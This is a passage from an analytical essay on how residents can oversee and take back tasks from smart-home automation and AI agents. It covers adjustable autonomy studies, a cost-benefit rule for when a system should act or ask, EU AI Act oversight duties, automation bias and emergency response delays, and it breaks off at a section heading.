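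*HAIF* (2026), a framework for workplace teams that use AI agents, requires that people can take back any delegated task "without friction or stigma". Its reason is that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. Households could also keep delegating more, even without that pressure, because nobody gets round to taking tasks back.

The table applies the three conditions to some existing and imagined devices, assuming typical designs.

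| Device | Who sets the goal | Would the user notice a failure? | Can she take the task back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating on a timer | The user | Yes, she feels cold | Yes, at the dial |
| Cruise control | The user | Yes, on the speedometer | Yes, with the brake |
| Fridge that orders the cheapest groceries | The user, if she chose price | Wrong items, yes; missed bargains, no | Yes, if she can cancel the order |
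| Door that unlocks for a known face | The user | Not if she is out | Too late once a stranger is inside |
| Fall detector | The user or a carer | Perhaps not until someone falls | Only if another person can keep watch |
| Car that stays shut in a no-parking zone | The authorities | Yes, at once | No, without an override |
| Doll that buys clothes | The manufacturer | Perhaps not | Only by returning the clothes |

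Want and colleagues use heating as their example. It runs unnoticed most of the time, and people can override it whenever they feel hot or cold. It meets the conditions because residents can feel for themselves when it fails, without relying on the software. Want and colleagues admit that extending the example is "quite a challenge", since most decisions are not a choice between too hot and too cold.

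The fridge is harder to judge. Its owner will notice if it orders the wrong milk, but not if it leaves out a cheaper shop that pays the manufacturer no commission. To find that out, she would have to compare prices herself, which is the work she delegated. People can therefore control what such a device delivers with little idea of whose goals it serves.

Unlike Brey's standard, none of the three conditions requires a machine to be right nearly all the time. A crude timer with a dial meets them, but a very accurate face-recognition lock may not, because its rare mistakes can happen when nobody is there to see and can be impossible to undo.

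People also delegate to surgeons and pilots, whose mistakes they might not notice and whose work they could not take over. This is often wise, but an airline passenger doesn't control the plane. She relies on the pilot's training, on inspections and on the law. People rely similarly on protective devices that act faster than they can, such as the anti-lock brakes that Tennenhouse mentions. The fall detector's owner must also rely on it in this way, because it is silent both when it is broken and when nobody has fallen. A test button would at least let the owner check every week that the alarm still sounds.

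## The view that users should set how much the system does on its own

Some researchers think users, rather than designers, should set how much a system does on its own and be able to change it later. They call this adjustable autonomy. Their reason is that a person who is happy to leave the heating to software may still want to pick her own music, and may want the software to do less when guests are staying.

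This view responds to the shortcomings of two kinds of intelligent home. In one, residents write the rules, often by fitting together jigsaw pieces on a screen. In the other, software called a learning agent watches what people do and derives the rules from it. Ball and Callaghan (2012), in *Explorations of Autonomy*, argue that neither suits everyone. A home that residents program can do only what they have the time, ability and inclination to program, and some people with disabilities could not program it at all. An agent spares residents this work, but they may not know what is happening, and correcting the agent can be a chore.

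Ball and Callaghan reproduce a ten-point scale of automation from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and then tells the person. Spiekermann's two versions of the fridge were roughly at levels 5 and 7. Silence counts as refusal at level 5 but as consent at level 6, so if the person is asleep when the message arrives, only the level 6 system will act.

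### How the Essex model works

Ball and Callaghan designed their own four-level model around the iSpace, a two-bedroom flat at the University of Essex with sensors and computer-controlled heating, lights, curtains and doors.

| Level | Who writes the rules | When a rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The agent, from what residents do | When the agent is confident enough |
| High autonomy | The agent, from what residents do | When a resident accepts or edits it |
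| Low autonomy | The resident, with suggestions on request | When the resident enters it |
| No autonomy | The resident alone | When the resident enters it |

Each rule has a confidence score between 0 and 1 and, in Ball and Callaghan's example, needs 0.9 to take effect. Suppose a resident closes the curtains at dusk and no existing rule covers this. The agent writes a rule with a score of 0.1 and adds 0.1 each time it sees her do it again. At full autonomy, the rule would take effect after the ninth evening, ignoring the slow decay of all the agent's scores. At high autonomy, the agent can raise the score only to 0.75, so it has to ask her for the remaining 0.15. At low autonomy, it cannot raise scores and uses its rules only as suggestions. With no autonomy, it learns nothing. A rule she writes herself stays at 1 and is available at every level.

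Residents can choose a different level of autonomy for each sub-system, such as the lights or the television. In *Intelligent Environments*, a chapter of the book *Intelligent Buildings*, Callaghan (2013) compares this to a music mixing desk. He also describes a version more like a dial, in which the user adjusts the threshold that a rule's score has to reach. In his design, occupants cannot change some rules that the building's owners or the authorities have fixed for safety or security.

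The four levels determine who writes the rules, not whether the home acts by itself. Even at "no autonomy", the lights come on automatically if the resident has written a rule for it. At "high autonomy", she approves a rule once and the system may then apply it hundreds of times without asking. The woman in the cold flat would probably have approved the sensible rule "if nobody is home, set the heating to 16". But the software wrongly inferred that nobody was home, and none of the four levels lets a resident check such an inference before the system acts on it. A veto at level 6 of the older scale might have helped her, because the system would have sent her a message before turning the heating down.

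### What people choose

Ball and Callaghan (2011), in *Perceptions of Autonomy*, described the four levels in an animated video and asked people about them in an online survey. The survey drew 159 responses in three months, mostly from people who had heard of it through the university, mailing lists or the researchers' own contacts. About two-thirds were 35 or younger, 70 per cent had a degree and 56 per cent had at least some programming experience. The respondents are a poor sample of lay users, although Ball and Callaghan consider them typical of likely buyers of such technology.

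When respondents rated each level separately, they rated programming the home themselves highest. More than 80 per cent called it useful or very useful, compared with about 70 per cent for each of the middle levels and 60 per cent for full autonomy. About 30 per cent gave full autonomy one of the two lowest ratings, but not all of them rejected it, since the second lowest was "somewhat useful".

The order changed when respondents had to choose a level for each of five sub-systems. The table gives the percentage who chose each level, leaving out the few who did not know.

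| Sub-system | None | Low | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 13 | 29 | 36 | 20 |
| Heating | 13 | 30 | 39 | 16 |
| Entertainment | 28 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| Security | 13 | 29 | 33 | 24 |
| Energy use | 3 | 28 | 39 | 28 |

On average, only 14 per cent chose to do all the programming themselves. This was the least popular choice, even though respondents had rated it the most useful level. Ball and Callaghan suggest that programming a whole home looked daunting once people thought about the details. Respondents may also have valued being able to write rules without wanting to write them all, which would make the two results compatible.

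Ball and Callaghan conclude more firmly from the differences between rows that people wanted more say over entertainment, which depends on taste and mood, than over heating. More than 80 per cent said they would find a separate setting for each sub-system useful or very useful. Ball and Callaghan report a similar, earlier finding from the Morphome project in Finland, which put automatic technology into people's homes. Its participants were happy to delegate lighting and the morning alarm but not going to bed, which depends on their mood, what they are doing and what is on television.

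In the later study, twenty people used the adjustable system in the iSpace. Half were women, all were between 20 and 45, 80 per cent had never programmed and 75 per cent had not heard of smart homes. They were therefore much closer to lay users than the survey's respondents were. On a tablet, they set up a simple scheme for the curtains, lights, air conditioning and television. They then added conditions such as the time of day, and finally conditions that depended on what they were doing or where they were. The researchers interviewed them afterwards about the levels they had chosen and why.

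Participants wanted direct control of entertainment and were happy to leave air conditioning to the agent. Many were wary of letting it control the curtains, which might open at an embarrassing moment. Ball and Callaghan report that people worried much less about control when the agent had high autonomy than when it had full autonomy, because it "put it in writing first". Others expected its constant requests for approval to annoy them. A few preferred more automation because they were afraid of breaking the system.

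Some participants would also have turned down the agent's autonomy when visitors came, so that it would not learn from the guests' behaviour. Many were less worried about privacy because they could stop the agent from monitoring part of the flat, though some still feared that outsiders could access their data.

These reasons for wanting a choice are sensible, but participants gave them after three short tasks. They had not lived with a rule that repeatedly went wrong, or had to remember to turn the autonomy back up after guests left. The study shows that people without programming experience can form clear preferences about these levels, but not that they would keep adjusting them.

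### Less control, but a better service

Users may not prefer the system they feel most in control of. In 2003, Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey compared three levels of interactivity in mobile phone services. *User experience of automation on context-aware applications* (Nova, 2007) quotes their definitions. In personalisation, users specify in advance how the service should behave in a given situation, such as by setting a phone to go silent during meetings. A passive context-aware service shows users updated information from its sensors and lets them decide what to change, so a phone might notify its owner that a meeting has started. An active context-aware service makes the change itself, so the phone would go silent without being set to do so.

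According to *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices* (Dey and Häkkilä, 2008), participants in three groups, one for each level, heard about the same range of real and hypothetical services. Each day they reported how they would have used each service, whether it would have been useful and what reservations they had. The researchers interviewed them at the end.

People in both context-aware groups felt less in control than those who specified their own settings, but they liked the services more. Barkhuus and Dey, who had expected people to prefer specifying their own settings, concluded that users will accept a large degree of autonomy from a service as long as it is useful enough to outweigh "the cost of limited control".

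The passive services left every decision to the user, just as the personalised ones did, yet people felt less in control with them. Feeling in control is therefore not a reliable guide to who makes the decisions. People may have felt less in control because being sensed is uncomfortable in itself, since participants worried that service providers could use the data to track them. Those with the more active services also didn't know how they could tell that a service was doing something for them, or why.

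The preference is weaker evidence than it looks. Each participant considered only one level of automation, so nobody chose between levels. Many of the services were also imaginary, so participants did not experience their mistakes, such as silencing a phone at the wrong time. Barkhuus and Dey themselves warned that people who liked the active services at first might become frustrated and turn them off. Dey and Häkkilä add that mobile phone owners have already given up some control, because others can reach them anywhere and at any time. People may be less willing to give up control in their own bedrooms.

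*Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users* describes a feasibility study in which people were willing to let a phone configure itself and did not feel a loss of control. The aim was to stop phones from interrupting people, since owners often forget to change the settings themselves. Perhaps people feel little loss of control when software takes over a task they often forget.

Barkhuus's dissertation, *The Context Gap*, argues for less system autonomy. She claims that a gap will always remain between what sensors can represent and how people understand a social situation. She therefore wants systems to inform users instead of acting for them, and users to describe their own situation and define how the system responds. This is close to the level of autonomy that her participants liked least. Her advice makes sense if people liked the active services because they imagined that they would work,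 but it also requires users to do the programming that most of Ball and Callaghan's respondents did not want to do alone.

### When to act, ask or wait

A system can also choose whether to act or ask the user at each decision. Mixed-initiative systems are based on this idea, and let either the person or the software take the next step. Ball and Callaghan mention the European project PERSIST, whose system ran on its own and asked the user for help when it was uncertain. They also cite a principle from Parasuraman and colleagues that a computer should not make a decision alone if a mistake would have very serious consequences, unless the computer is very reliable.

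Simple arithmetic makes that principle exact. Suppose an action is worth b to the user if she wants it and −c if she doesn't, and let p be the probability that she wants it. Acting is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average and doing nothing is worth zero, so the system should act only when p is greater than c/(b + c). If opening the curtains at the right time is worth 4 and opening them at the wrong time is worth −16, the system should open them only when p is above 16/20, or 0.8.

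Now suppose the system can ask first, and each question places a burden of a on the user. If she says yes, the system acts, and if she says no, it does nothing, so asking is worth pb − a. This is better than doing nothing when p is above a/b. Acting without asking is better than asking only when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p)c, is smaller than a, so p must be above 1 − a/c. If a is 1, the system should leave the curtains alone when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and about 0.94, and act on its own above that, whereas without the option of asking it should act whenever p is above 0.8.

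At p = 0.85, for example, opening the curtains without asking is worth 3.4 − 2.4 = 1, while asking first is worth 3.4 − 1 = 2.4. The table shows the same calculation for three actions, with invented values for the penalty for a mistake.

| Action | Benefit | Cost of a mistake | Cost of asking | Do nothing below | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
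| Open the curtains | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Unlock the front door | 4 | 400 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9975 |

The system should never ask about the lamp, because the question is as much trouble as the mistake. It should ask about the door unless it expects to be wrong less than once in 400 times. This fits what many people in the iSpace said about lights and curtains, but the survey less well. A mistake in the security system could be far worse than a cold room, yet 24 per cent of respondents wanted security to be fully autonomous and only 16 per cent wanted this for heating. Ball and Callaghan suggest that people already know and trust electronic security systems, and respondents may have been thinking more about the benefit of a locked door than the danger of an open one.

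The calculation assumes that the user answers correctly and that each question annoys the user equally, but neither assumption will probably hold for long. Participants in Barkhuus and Dey's study worried about several services demanding their attention at once, and the tenth question of the evening is more annoying than the first. With the values for the curtains, asking is never the best choice once the penalty for a question exceeds 3.2. A system that has already asked too many questions should therefore do less, or act alone more often, even though its guesses are no better than before.

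### When the estimate is wrong

The user can supply b, c and a, at least roughly, but p is the system's own estimate. If p is too high, the system will act without asking when it should have asked. Suppose the software estimates a 95 per cent chance that the resident wants the curtains open when the true figure is 70 per cent. It opens them without asking, which on average leaves her worse off by 2 each time, whereas asking would have left her better off by 1.8. She might have chosen "ask me when you are unsure" and reasonably think that this protected her. How well software can infer what people want is a separate factual question, but how well this setting works depends on the answer.

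The high level in Ball and Callaghan's model is safer in this respect, because the agent must get approval for a new rule however confident it is. Their full level has no such protection. It also raises a rule's score each time the rule affects the home, whether or not the resident welcomed the result. She can write her own rule with a score of 1, but only if she has noticed the problem and traced it to a rule.

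A designer could test the software's confidence estimates by recording them and checking whether the resident wanted each action. If the estimates are accurate, the resident will have wanted about 95 of every hundred actions rated at 95 per cent confidence. Lights and heating would produce enough cases within weeks, but the software might control a front door for years before making a mistake, and that mistake could let in a burglar.

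### Too many settings, chosen too early

Letting users decide how much to delegate gives them another thing to manage. The five sub-systems in the survey need five settings. The home with 40 devices from the earlier calculation needs 40 settings if each device has its own, and 160 if each of two residents wants separate settings for weekdays and weekends. Grouping devices by sub-system reduces the number of settings, but doesn't suit someone who wants automatic lights in the hall and manual ones in the bedroom.

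Approving rules also takes work. In his chapter, Callaghan says that a fully autonomous agent took about two days to learn some 200 rules for a typical user in a single room. At ten seconds per rule, approving them all would have taken the user 33 minutes. Five such rooms would take nearly three hours, and ten seconds is hardly enough to work out how a new rule will interact with the other 199. In *Some Problems with the Notion of Context Aware Computing*, Erickson describes a car that locks its own doors. An extra rule might have prevented the trouble he had with it, but an active dog or toddler could still cause the doors to lock at a bad moment. He fears that as such rules accumulate, people will be less able to control or even understand what is going on around them.

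Users also have to choose a level of automation before they have experienced it. Ball and Callaghan found that opinions shifted within a single questionnaire, and expected further shifts once people had lived in a real intelligent home. Some respondents wanted to start with a lot of automation and reduce it as they learned to manage the system, while others wanted to start with little and increase it as they came to trust the agent. No factory setting suits both groups, and people who never change the setting will keep the manufacturer's choice.

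In a shared home, it is also unclear whose setting should apply. Callaghan describes a "corporate identity method" in which the agent treats a group of people as one persona, much as the law treats a company. This gives the agent a single set of habits to learn from, but it does not resolve disagreements over the setting, such as when a teenager wants "no autonomy" in his bedroom and his parents have set the whole house to "full".

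### How designers could reduce the work

Designers can let residents judge the agent's suggestions before it acts on its own. Many participants in the iSpace said they would give the agent a chance to show that it could handle harder tasks, and might then allow it more autonomy. The low autonomy level suits this well because residents can compare the agent's suggestions with what they would have done themselves. At "no autonomy" they see no suggestions, so they can't tell how good the agent is.

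Users can also set limits by what is at stake, instead of by device. Ball and Callaghan cite four ways of adjusting an agent's autonomy that Bradshaw and colleagues identified: changing what it is allowed to do, which tasks it has to do, what resources it can use and what it is capable of doing. A household AI agent that shops and pays bills could have a weekly budget of 50 pounds and no permission to unlock doors. Such limits are easy to understand and, if something other than the agent enforces them, they hold even when the agent's estimate of p is badly wrong. The limits do not improve the agent's choices, so it could still spend the 50 pounds on the wrong groceries.

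Two proposals from 2026 for AI agents in general or at work would add to this if a manufacturer applied them to homes. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks, which could mean that the agent asks before it sends money or lets someone in, even at the highest autonomy setting. Under *HAIF*'s rule about taking tasks back, turning autonomy down should be no harder than turning it up. If users can accept "let the assistant handle this from now on" with one tap but must go through four menus to reverse it, autonomy will tend to rise regardless of what they want.

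The hardest problem is that people forget their settings, as Dimitrios did in the ISTAG story. Barkhuus advises designers to evaluate a system again in its real surroundings after some time in use. A home could do this on a small scale by letting permissions expire. After three months, the agent would list what it had done on its own and go back to asking until the resident renewed its permission. If she ignored the message about grocery orders, the worst result would be an empty fridge. Permission for frost protection should not expire, because the resident may be on holiday and the pipes could burst before she answers.

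## The view that lay users cannot oversee these systems and experts must

The views so far all leave residents with a job, whether that is overruling the system, setting its goals or choosing how much it may do alone. A fourth view is that people without technical training cannot do the larger job of checking that the system works as it should, so specialists must do it for them. The argument has five steps:

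1. To oversee a system, a person needs up-to-date knowledge of how it behaves.
2. Getting that knowledge takes technical expertise, access to the software and its data, and time.
3. Lay users lack all three.
4. Lay users therefore cannot oversee the system.
5. Somebody must oversee it, so the job falls to specialists, regulators and the makers of certified products.

Several researchers have argued that lay users cannot oversee these systems. Duquenoy and Whitehouse, in *A 21st Century Ethical Debate*, argue that most of the ethical problems facing individual users arise because they may have little knowledge of a system or little control over it, particularly when they cannot see it. They ask how such users are informed before they consent, and how fully. Ball, Callaghan and Gardner, in *Achieving Human-Agent Teamwork In eHealth Based Pervasive Intelligent Environments*, add that some users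 would be unwilling or unable to program a system even if programming were much simpler. Neither paper tests its argument on users.

The argument is convincing if overseeing a system includes auditing it, since few residents could read the code or make sense of the hub's log. It is much weaker if overseeing only means being able to stop or reverse one action, as the example of the driver with the injured passenger showed.

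Residents' lack of expertise is also harder to fix than their lack of access. A law can make a manufacturer hand over data, but that would not give residents an engineer's training. Even if lay users cannot oversee these systems, it doesn't follow that experts can.

### Whether anyone will understand them

Robin Milner, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, doubted that experts were ready to oversee these systems. In the abstract of his lecture *Ubiquitous Computing: Shall We Understand It?*, he saw little chance of extending existing ways of producing software to systems orders of magnitude larger. In *Understanding Ubiquitous Computing* (2008), he asked how anyone could hope to understand such a system, whether as the engineer building it, the scientist analysing it or the user inside it.

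In his slides *The Space and Motion of Large Informatic Systems* (2008), he listed what would be new about these systems. They would continually make decisions that people used to make, might be 100 times the size of existing systems, would adapt while running and would interact with one another. The University of Cambridge's web page *Ubiquitous Computing*, which summarises his proposal, cites the patchy reliability of large systems at the time as a reason for caution.

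Milner's remedy was a "tower of models". A model in his sense consists of some things and an account of how they behave, and each model explains the one below it. For the heating in the cold flat, the top of the tower might be the sentence "the living room is at 20 degrees whenever someone is home". The rules would come below it, then the program that carries them out, then the circuits, and finally the flat itself. Engineers can sometimes prove that one level matches the next, and Milner mentions French researchers who explained the software of an Airbus with logical formulae.

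Experts cannot prove that a model matches the physical world, because only observation can support that. An engineer could prove that a heating program follows its rule and still not know that its motion sensor misses a woman sitting at her desk, which she is better placed to notice than any engineer.

Milner also thought that different models would suit different people, including non-experts. A resident might need only the top of the tower, provided that someone competent had checked the levels below. Checking is harder with a learned model, because it contains no rule that an engineer can compare with the sentence at the top.

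In *Discussion on Robin Milner's First Computer Journal Lecture*, Chalmers replied that a single global system would be too large to analyse or understand. He argued for many separate cells that manage themselves and interact, much as software engineers break a large program into components. A home could be one such cell.

Milner's doubts mean that anyone who wants experts to take over smart homes has to show that experts can oversee them. The doubts do not show that engineers cannot understand a smart home, because he was proposing a programme of research and had in mind systems far larger than a flat with 40 devices.

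### Lifts and household wiring

Lifts are the best precedent for leaving oversight to experts. Passengers ride in them every day without knowing how the controller chooses which call to answer or how the brakes work. Engineers design lifts to a common standard and inspectors check them at intervals. If the car descends too fast, a mechanical device grips the rails and holds it. Passengers can do little more than choose a floor, hold the door and press the alarm.

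Expert oversight works well for lifts partly because everyone agrees that a lift should take passengers safely to the floor they chose. An inspector can test this without knowing anything about the passengers, but whether the heating should have been on at three o'clock depends on who was in the flat and what they wanted. A lift also behaves much the same from one inspection to the next, whereas a software update can change a certified thermostat's behaviour overnight.

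Household wiring is a closer comparison because no two homes have the same combination of appliances. An electrician can still make the wiring reasonably safe without examining every kettle and lamp. A 16-amp circuit breaker cuts the current if the appliances on its circuit together draw well over 16 amps (about 3.7 kilowatts at 230 volts), whatever they are. The resident can plug in something the electrician has never seen, and can reset the breaker or turn off the main switch herself.

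Some parts of an intelligent home could work like this. An engineer can fit a thermostat that never lets a room fall below 5 degrees, a motor that stops when a curtain meets resistance and a front door that always opens by hand from inside. These limits hold even if the software above them is badly wrong. But they protect people only from harm that an engineer can describe in advance and measure. For example, they would allow a flat to stay at 16 degrees even if the woman living there was cold.

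### What European law requires

European Union law gives manufacturers and trained overseers most of the work, while leaving residents a few simple powers.

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 14 also requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". These powers let people supervise, override and interrupt the system, but they do not include a right to audit its code.

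According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The deployer is the person or organisation using the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

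This arrangement suits an office better than a home. According to the European Commission's *Recital 13*, people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act also exempts them from deployers' obligations. An employer who runs a high-risk system in its building must appoint a competent overseer, but a resident with the same system need not, and the Act does not require anyone else to appoint one for her. The manufacturer must still make a product that can be overseen, but there may be nobody in the home to carry out the measures it leaves to the deployer.

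These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Manufacturers may still sell a model that was on the market by the relevant date, unless they significantly change its design. Someone who buys a high-risk system in 2029 may therefore get one that never had to comply with Article 14.

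The Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act also matter at home. The table gives the dates in each law as originally adopted.

| Law | Who has the duty | What the user gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A system that a person can follow, override and stop | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machinery | An emergency stop on most machines | January 2027, replacing similar rules |
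| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Secure settings and security updates | December 2027 for most duties |
| Data Act | Companies that hold a connected product's data | Access to the data and the right to pass it on | September 2025 |

The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to be easy to see and quick to reach, and to halt the dangerous process without creating new dangers. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine, only make restarting possible. The woman's switch from "Away" to "Home" in the cold flat did not last in this way. The regulation generally covers robot lawnmowers but excludes most household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

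The Cyber Resilience Act protects users mainly against attackers. It requires stricter checks before sale for products such as smart locks, alarms and baby monitors. A system can meet all the Act's requirements and still wrongly register a flat as empty because the hall is quiet.

The Data Act does most to weaken the claim that lay users lack access. Someone who owns or rents a connected product can ask for the data it generates and have that data sent to a repairer or another company. The woman could therefore obtain her motion sensor's readings and get help from someone who understands them. The right does not generally cover what a company infers from the data, so she might not get the conclusion that she was out, or the reasoning behind it.

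### Home products outside Article 14

Article 14 will not cover most things in an intelligent home, because they are not high-risk under the Act. When a product's AI is high-risk, it is usually because the AI is a "safety component" and the product needs an independent assessment under certain European safety laws. The Omnibus narrowed the category of safety components by excluding AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, user assistance or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

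A wireless connection will not bring a product in either. Radio law can require an independent assessment, but under the Omnibus an assessment only of matters such as interference does not count. The table applies these rules to some typical products. Its entries are interpretations of the law, and a court or regulator could decide otherwise.

| Product | Article 14 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning thermostat, lights or curtains | Outside | Comfort and convenience |
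| Fridge that orders food | Outside | Convenience |
| Lock that opens for the resident's face | Probably outside | It confirms one person's identity and needs no independent safety assessment |
| Robot lawnmower | Not directly | The Omnibus moved machinery to its own law |
| Car | Not directly | Vehicles have their own safety rules |
| AI that shuts off the gas in a faulty boiler | Probably inside | It prevents injury, and gas appliances need an independent assessment |
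| AI that controls a lift's brakes | Probably inside | It prevents injury, and lifts need an independent assessment |

The European Commission must add equivalent requirements for machinery to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Buyers of AI-controlled machines should then get similar protection under that regulation.

Leaving out the thermostat is reasonable because residents can notice and correct its mistakes. The lock is more troubling because its mistakes can be dangerous and go unseen, yet Article 14 will probably give its owner no right to understand or override it. She depends on the Cyber Resilience Act, which is better suited to keeping out hackers than to preventing the lock from mistaking a stranger for her.

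Manufacturers also have some influence over how the law classifies their products. The European Union defines a safety function by the product's intended purpose, "as determined by the provider". A company could describe its fall detector as a convenience for families, although the rule about dangerous failures limits how much this would help.

### Whether required oversight works

If trained people with a legal duty to oversee AI do it badly, untrained residents are unlikely to do better. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed policies that require officials to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, although the evidence suggests they cannot. People tend to defer to the algorithm in some cases and overrule it for poor reasons in others. Green argues that the policies do harm because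 the presence of a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for it.

Green would put institutions in charge instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works and get public approval. This supports the view that lay users need others to check systems for them. But it counts against the idea that expert oversight is enough, since many of the overseers he discusses are professionals.

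Later work supports the same conclusion. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, professionals in human resources and banking made decisions with advice from an AI system. They knew their field and had the authority to reject the advice, but they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants indicated that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

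Article 14 asks providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough. They argue that the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address these factors. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to reflect research on how people work with AI.

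More accurate systems may even make the problem worse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accuracy creates trust and that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice its failures. If a face-recognition lock makes 20 decisions a day and gets one in 2,000 wrong, its owner would see about one mistake every hundred days, and few people would keep checking for that long. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, also warns that human oversight is not meant to be a catch-all for managing risk.

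This research concerns people who judge a stream of recommendations, often without finding out which were wrong. It is good evidence against asking anyone, lay or expert, to watch a mostly reliable system for rare errors. It provides much less evidence about faults that people can feel for themselves, such as a cold room.

### What experts cannot do for a household

Experts would also have to oversee a very large number of homes. Ball and colleagues consider it obviously infeasible for an expert, or even a team, to develop, tailor and continuously maintain a system for each of many users. In a country with 30 million homes, one hour of expert attention per home each month would take 360 million hours a year, or 225,000 specialists working 1,600 hours each. An hour a month would not have caught the mistake on that January afternoon.

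One reply is that experts should check designs instead of individual homes. A single team can examine a thermostat that a million people will buy, just as engineers certify a model of circuit breaker rather than every use of it. Experts would then have a manageable number of things to check, and most product safety already works this way.

But certifying each product does not make the whole home safe or sensible. Duquenoy and Whitehouse cite a warning from Simoncini and colleagues that the failure of single elements can have cascading effects that nobody could foresee at first sight. Problems can also arise when nothing fails. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner sets off the motion sensor in the hall every morning after the resident has left for work. The hub registers the home as occupied, so it turns up the heating and leaves the alarm off, even though the cleaner, sensor, hub and alarm have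 all worked as their makers promised.

Testing every combination is infeasible. The home with 40 devices has 780 possible pairs, not counting larger groups or different settings. Defenders of certification can reply that the hub's maker should be responsible for how devices work together, because their data pass through the hub. The maker could limit what one device can cause another to do, for instance by never letting a motion sensor alone switch off the alarm. This is Chalmers's idea of separate cells on a smaller scale, and it would prevent many bad interactions without anyone having to predict them all. It works less well in homes where devices communicate through several companies' servers and no single hub controls them.

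Even a perfect inspector might not want what the resident wants. Duquenoy and Whitehouse consider what should happen when devices compete for limited bandwidth or storage and some communications are more important than others. They ask "Important to whom?" and whether the user, the market, the government or the design team should decide. An expert's ability to find out which message arrives first does not settle which one should.

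Ball and colleagues' own example shows that a resident can know something an expert may not. Simon, an invented student with poor sight, needs at least 650 lux of light to read. He has programmed his lights at home to provide it, but he isn't allowed to program the library's and has to rely on his phone to negotiate with the room. A lighting engineer could certify that both rooms meet the standard for ordinary readers and still leave Simon unable to read. Simon can tell the engineer how much light he needs, and the engineer can make sure that the lights provide it safely.

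Supporters of expert oversight can accept this division. Experts would set limits to protect people from fire, injury and intrusion, and residents would decide everything within those limits, as with the landlord's minimum temperature.

However, the limits themselves can involve a choice between values, as with the locked door and the father with dementia. Certifying the lock would show that it works reliably, but not whose decision it should enforce. The public approval Green calls for could help with rules that apply to everyone, such as whether such locks must always open from inside, but it would not settle whether this family should lock the door tonight.

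## Whether a person can step in fast enough in an emergency

A resident who knows exactly what to do may still do it too late. She can prevent harm only if her control latency, the delay before her intervention takes effect, is shorter than the time until the harm occurs. A late intervention still limits the damage when harm builds up gradually, as in a flood, but it may achieve nothing in a collision.

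### Where the time goes

Control latency has seven parts. A sign of the problem has to reach a sensor or a person. Someone then has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and reach the control. The command has to travel to the device, and the device needs time to act, such as the time a valve takes to close or a car takes to slow down.

Suppose a pipe bursts behind a kitchen cupboard and leaks 10 litres a minute. The table compares three responses, using invented times. One resident has only a stopcock, the tap that shuts off the water to the house. Another has a leak sensor that alerts her phone and a motorised valve she can close from an app. In the last column, the valve closes by itself.

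| Part of the delay | Stopcock | Alert and app | Automatic valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 min | 4 s | 4 s |
| Noticing | 1 min 30 s | 20 s | 0 |
| Understanding | 1 min | 20 s | 1 s |
| Deciding | 30 s | 10 s | 0 |
| Reaching the control | 2 min 45 s | 10 s | 0 |
| Transmission | 0 | 2 s | 1 s |
| Closing the valve | 15 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| **Total** | **8 min** | **1 min 10 s** | **10 s** |
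| **Water lost** | **80 litres** | **About 12 litres** | **Under 2 litres** |

The automatic valve needs no decision during the emergency because somebody set its threshold in advance. The resident can set it herself when she installs the valve, so she may have some control over the response even though she is too slow to carry it out.

Her lack of training explains little of the delay. A plumber staying in the house would understand the problem sooner and might find the stopcock faster, but would still have to see the water and get to the kitchen. An alert and a control within reach save almost seven minutes without any training. Slow response is therefore a reason to doubt human intervention in general more than lay users in particular, and handing the job to a distant expert could make the delay longer.

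None of this helps if nobody is available to respond. If the resident is at work for eight hours with her phone switched off, a leak of 10 litres a minute releases 4,800 litres in that time.

### The cost of false closures

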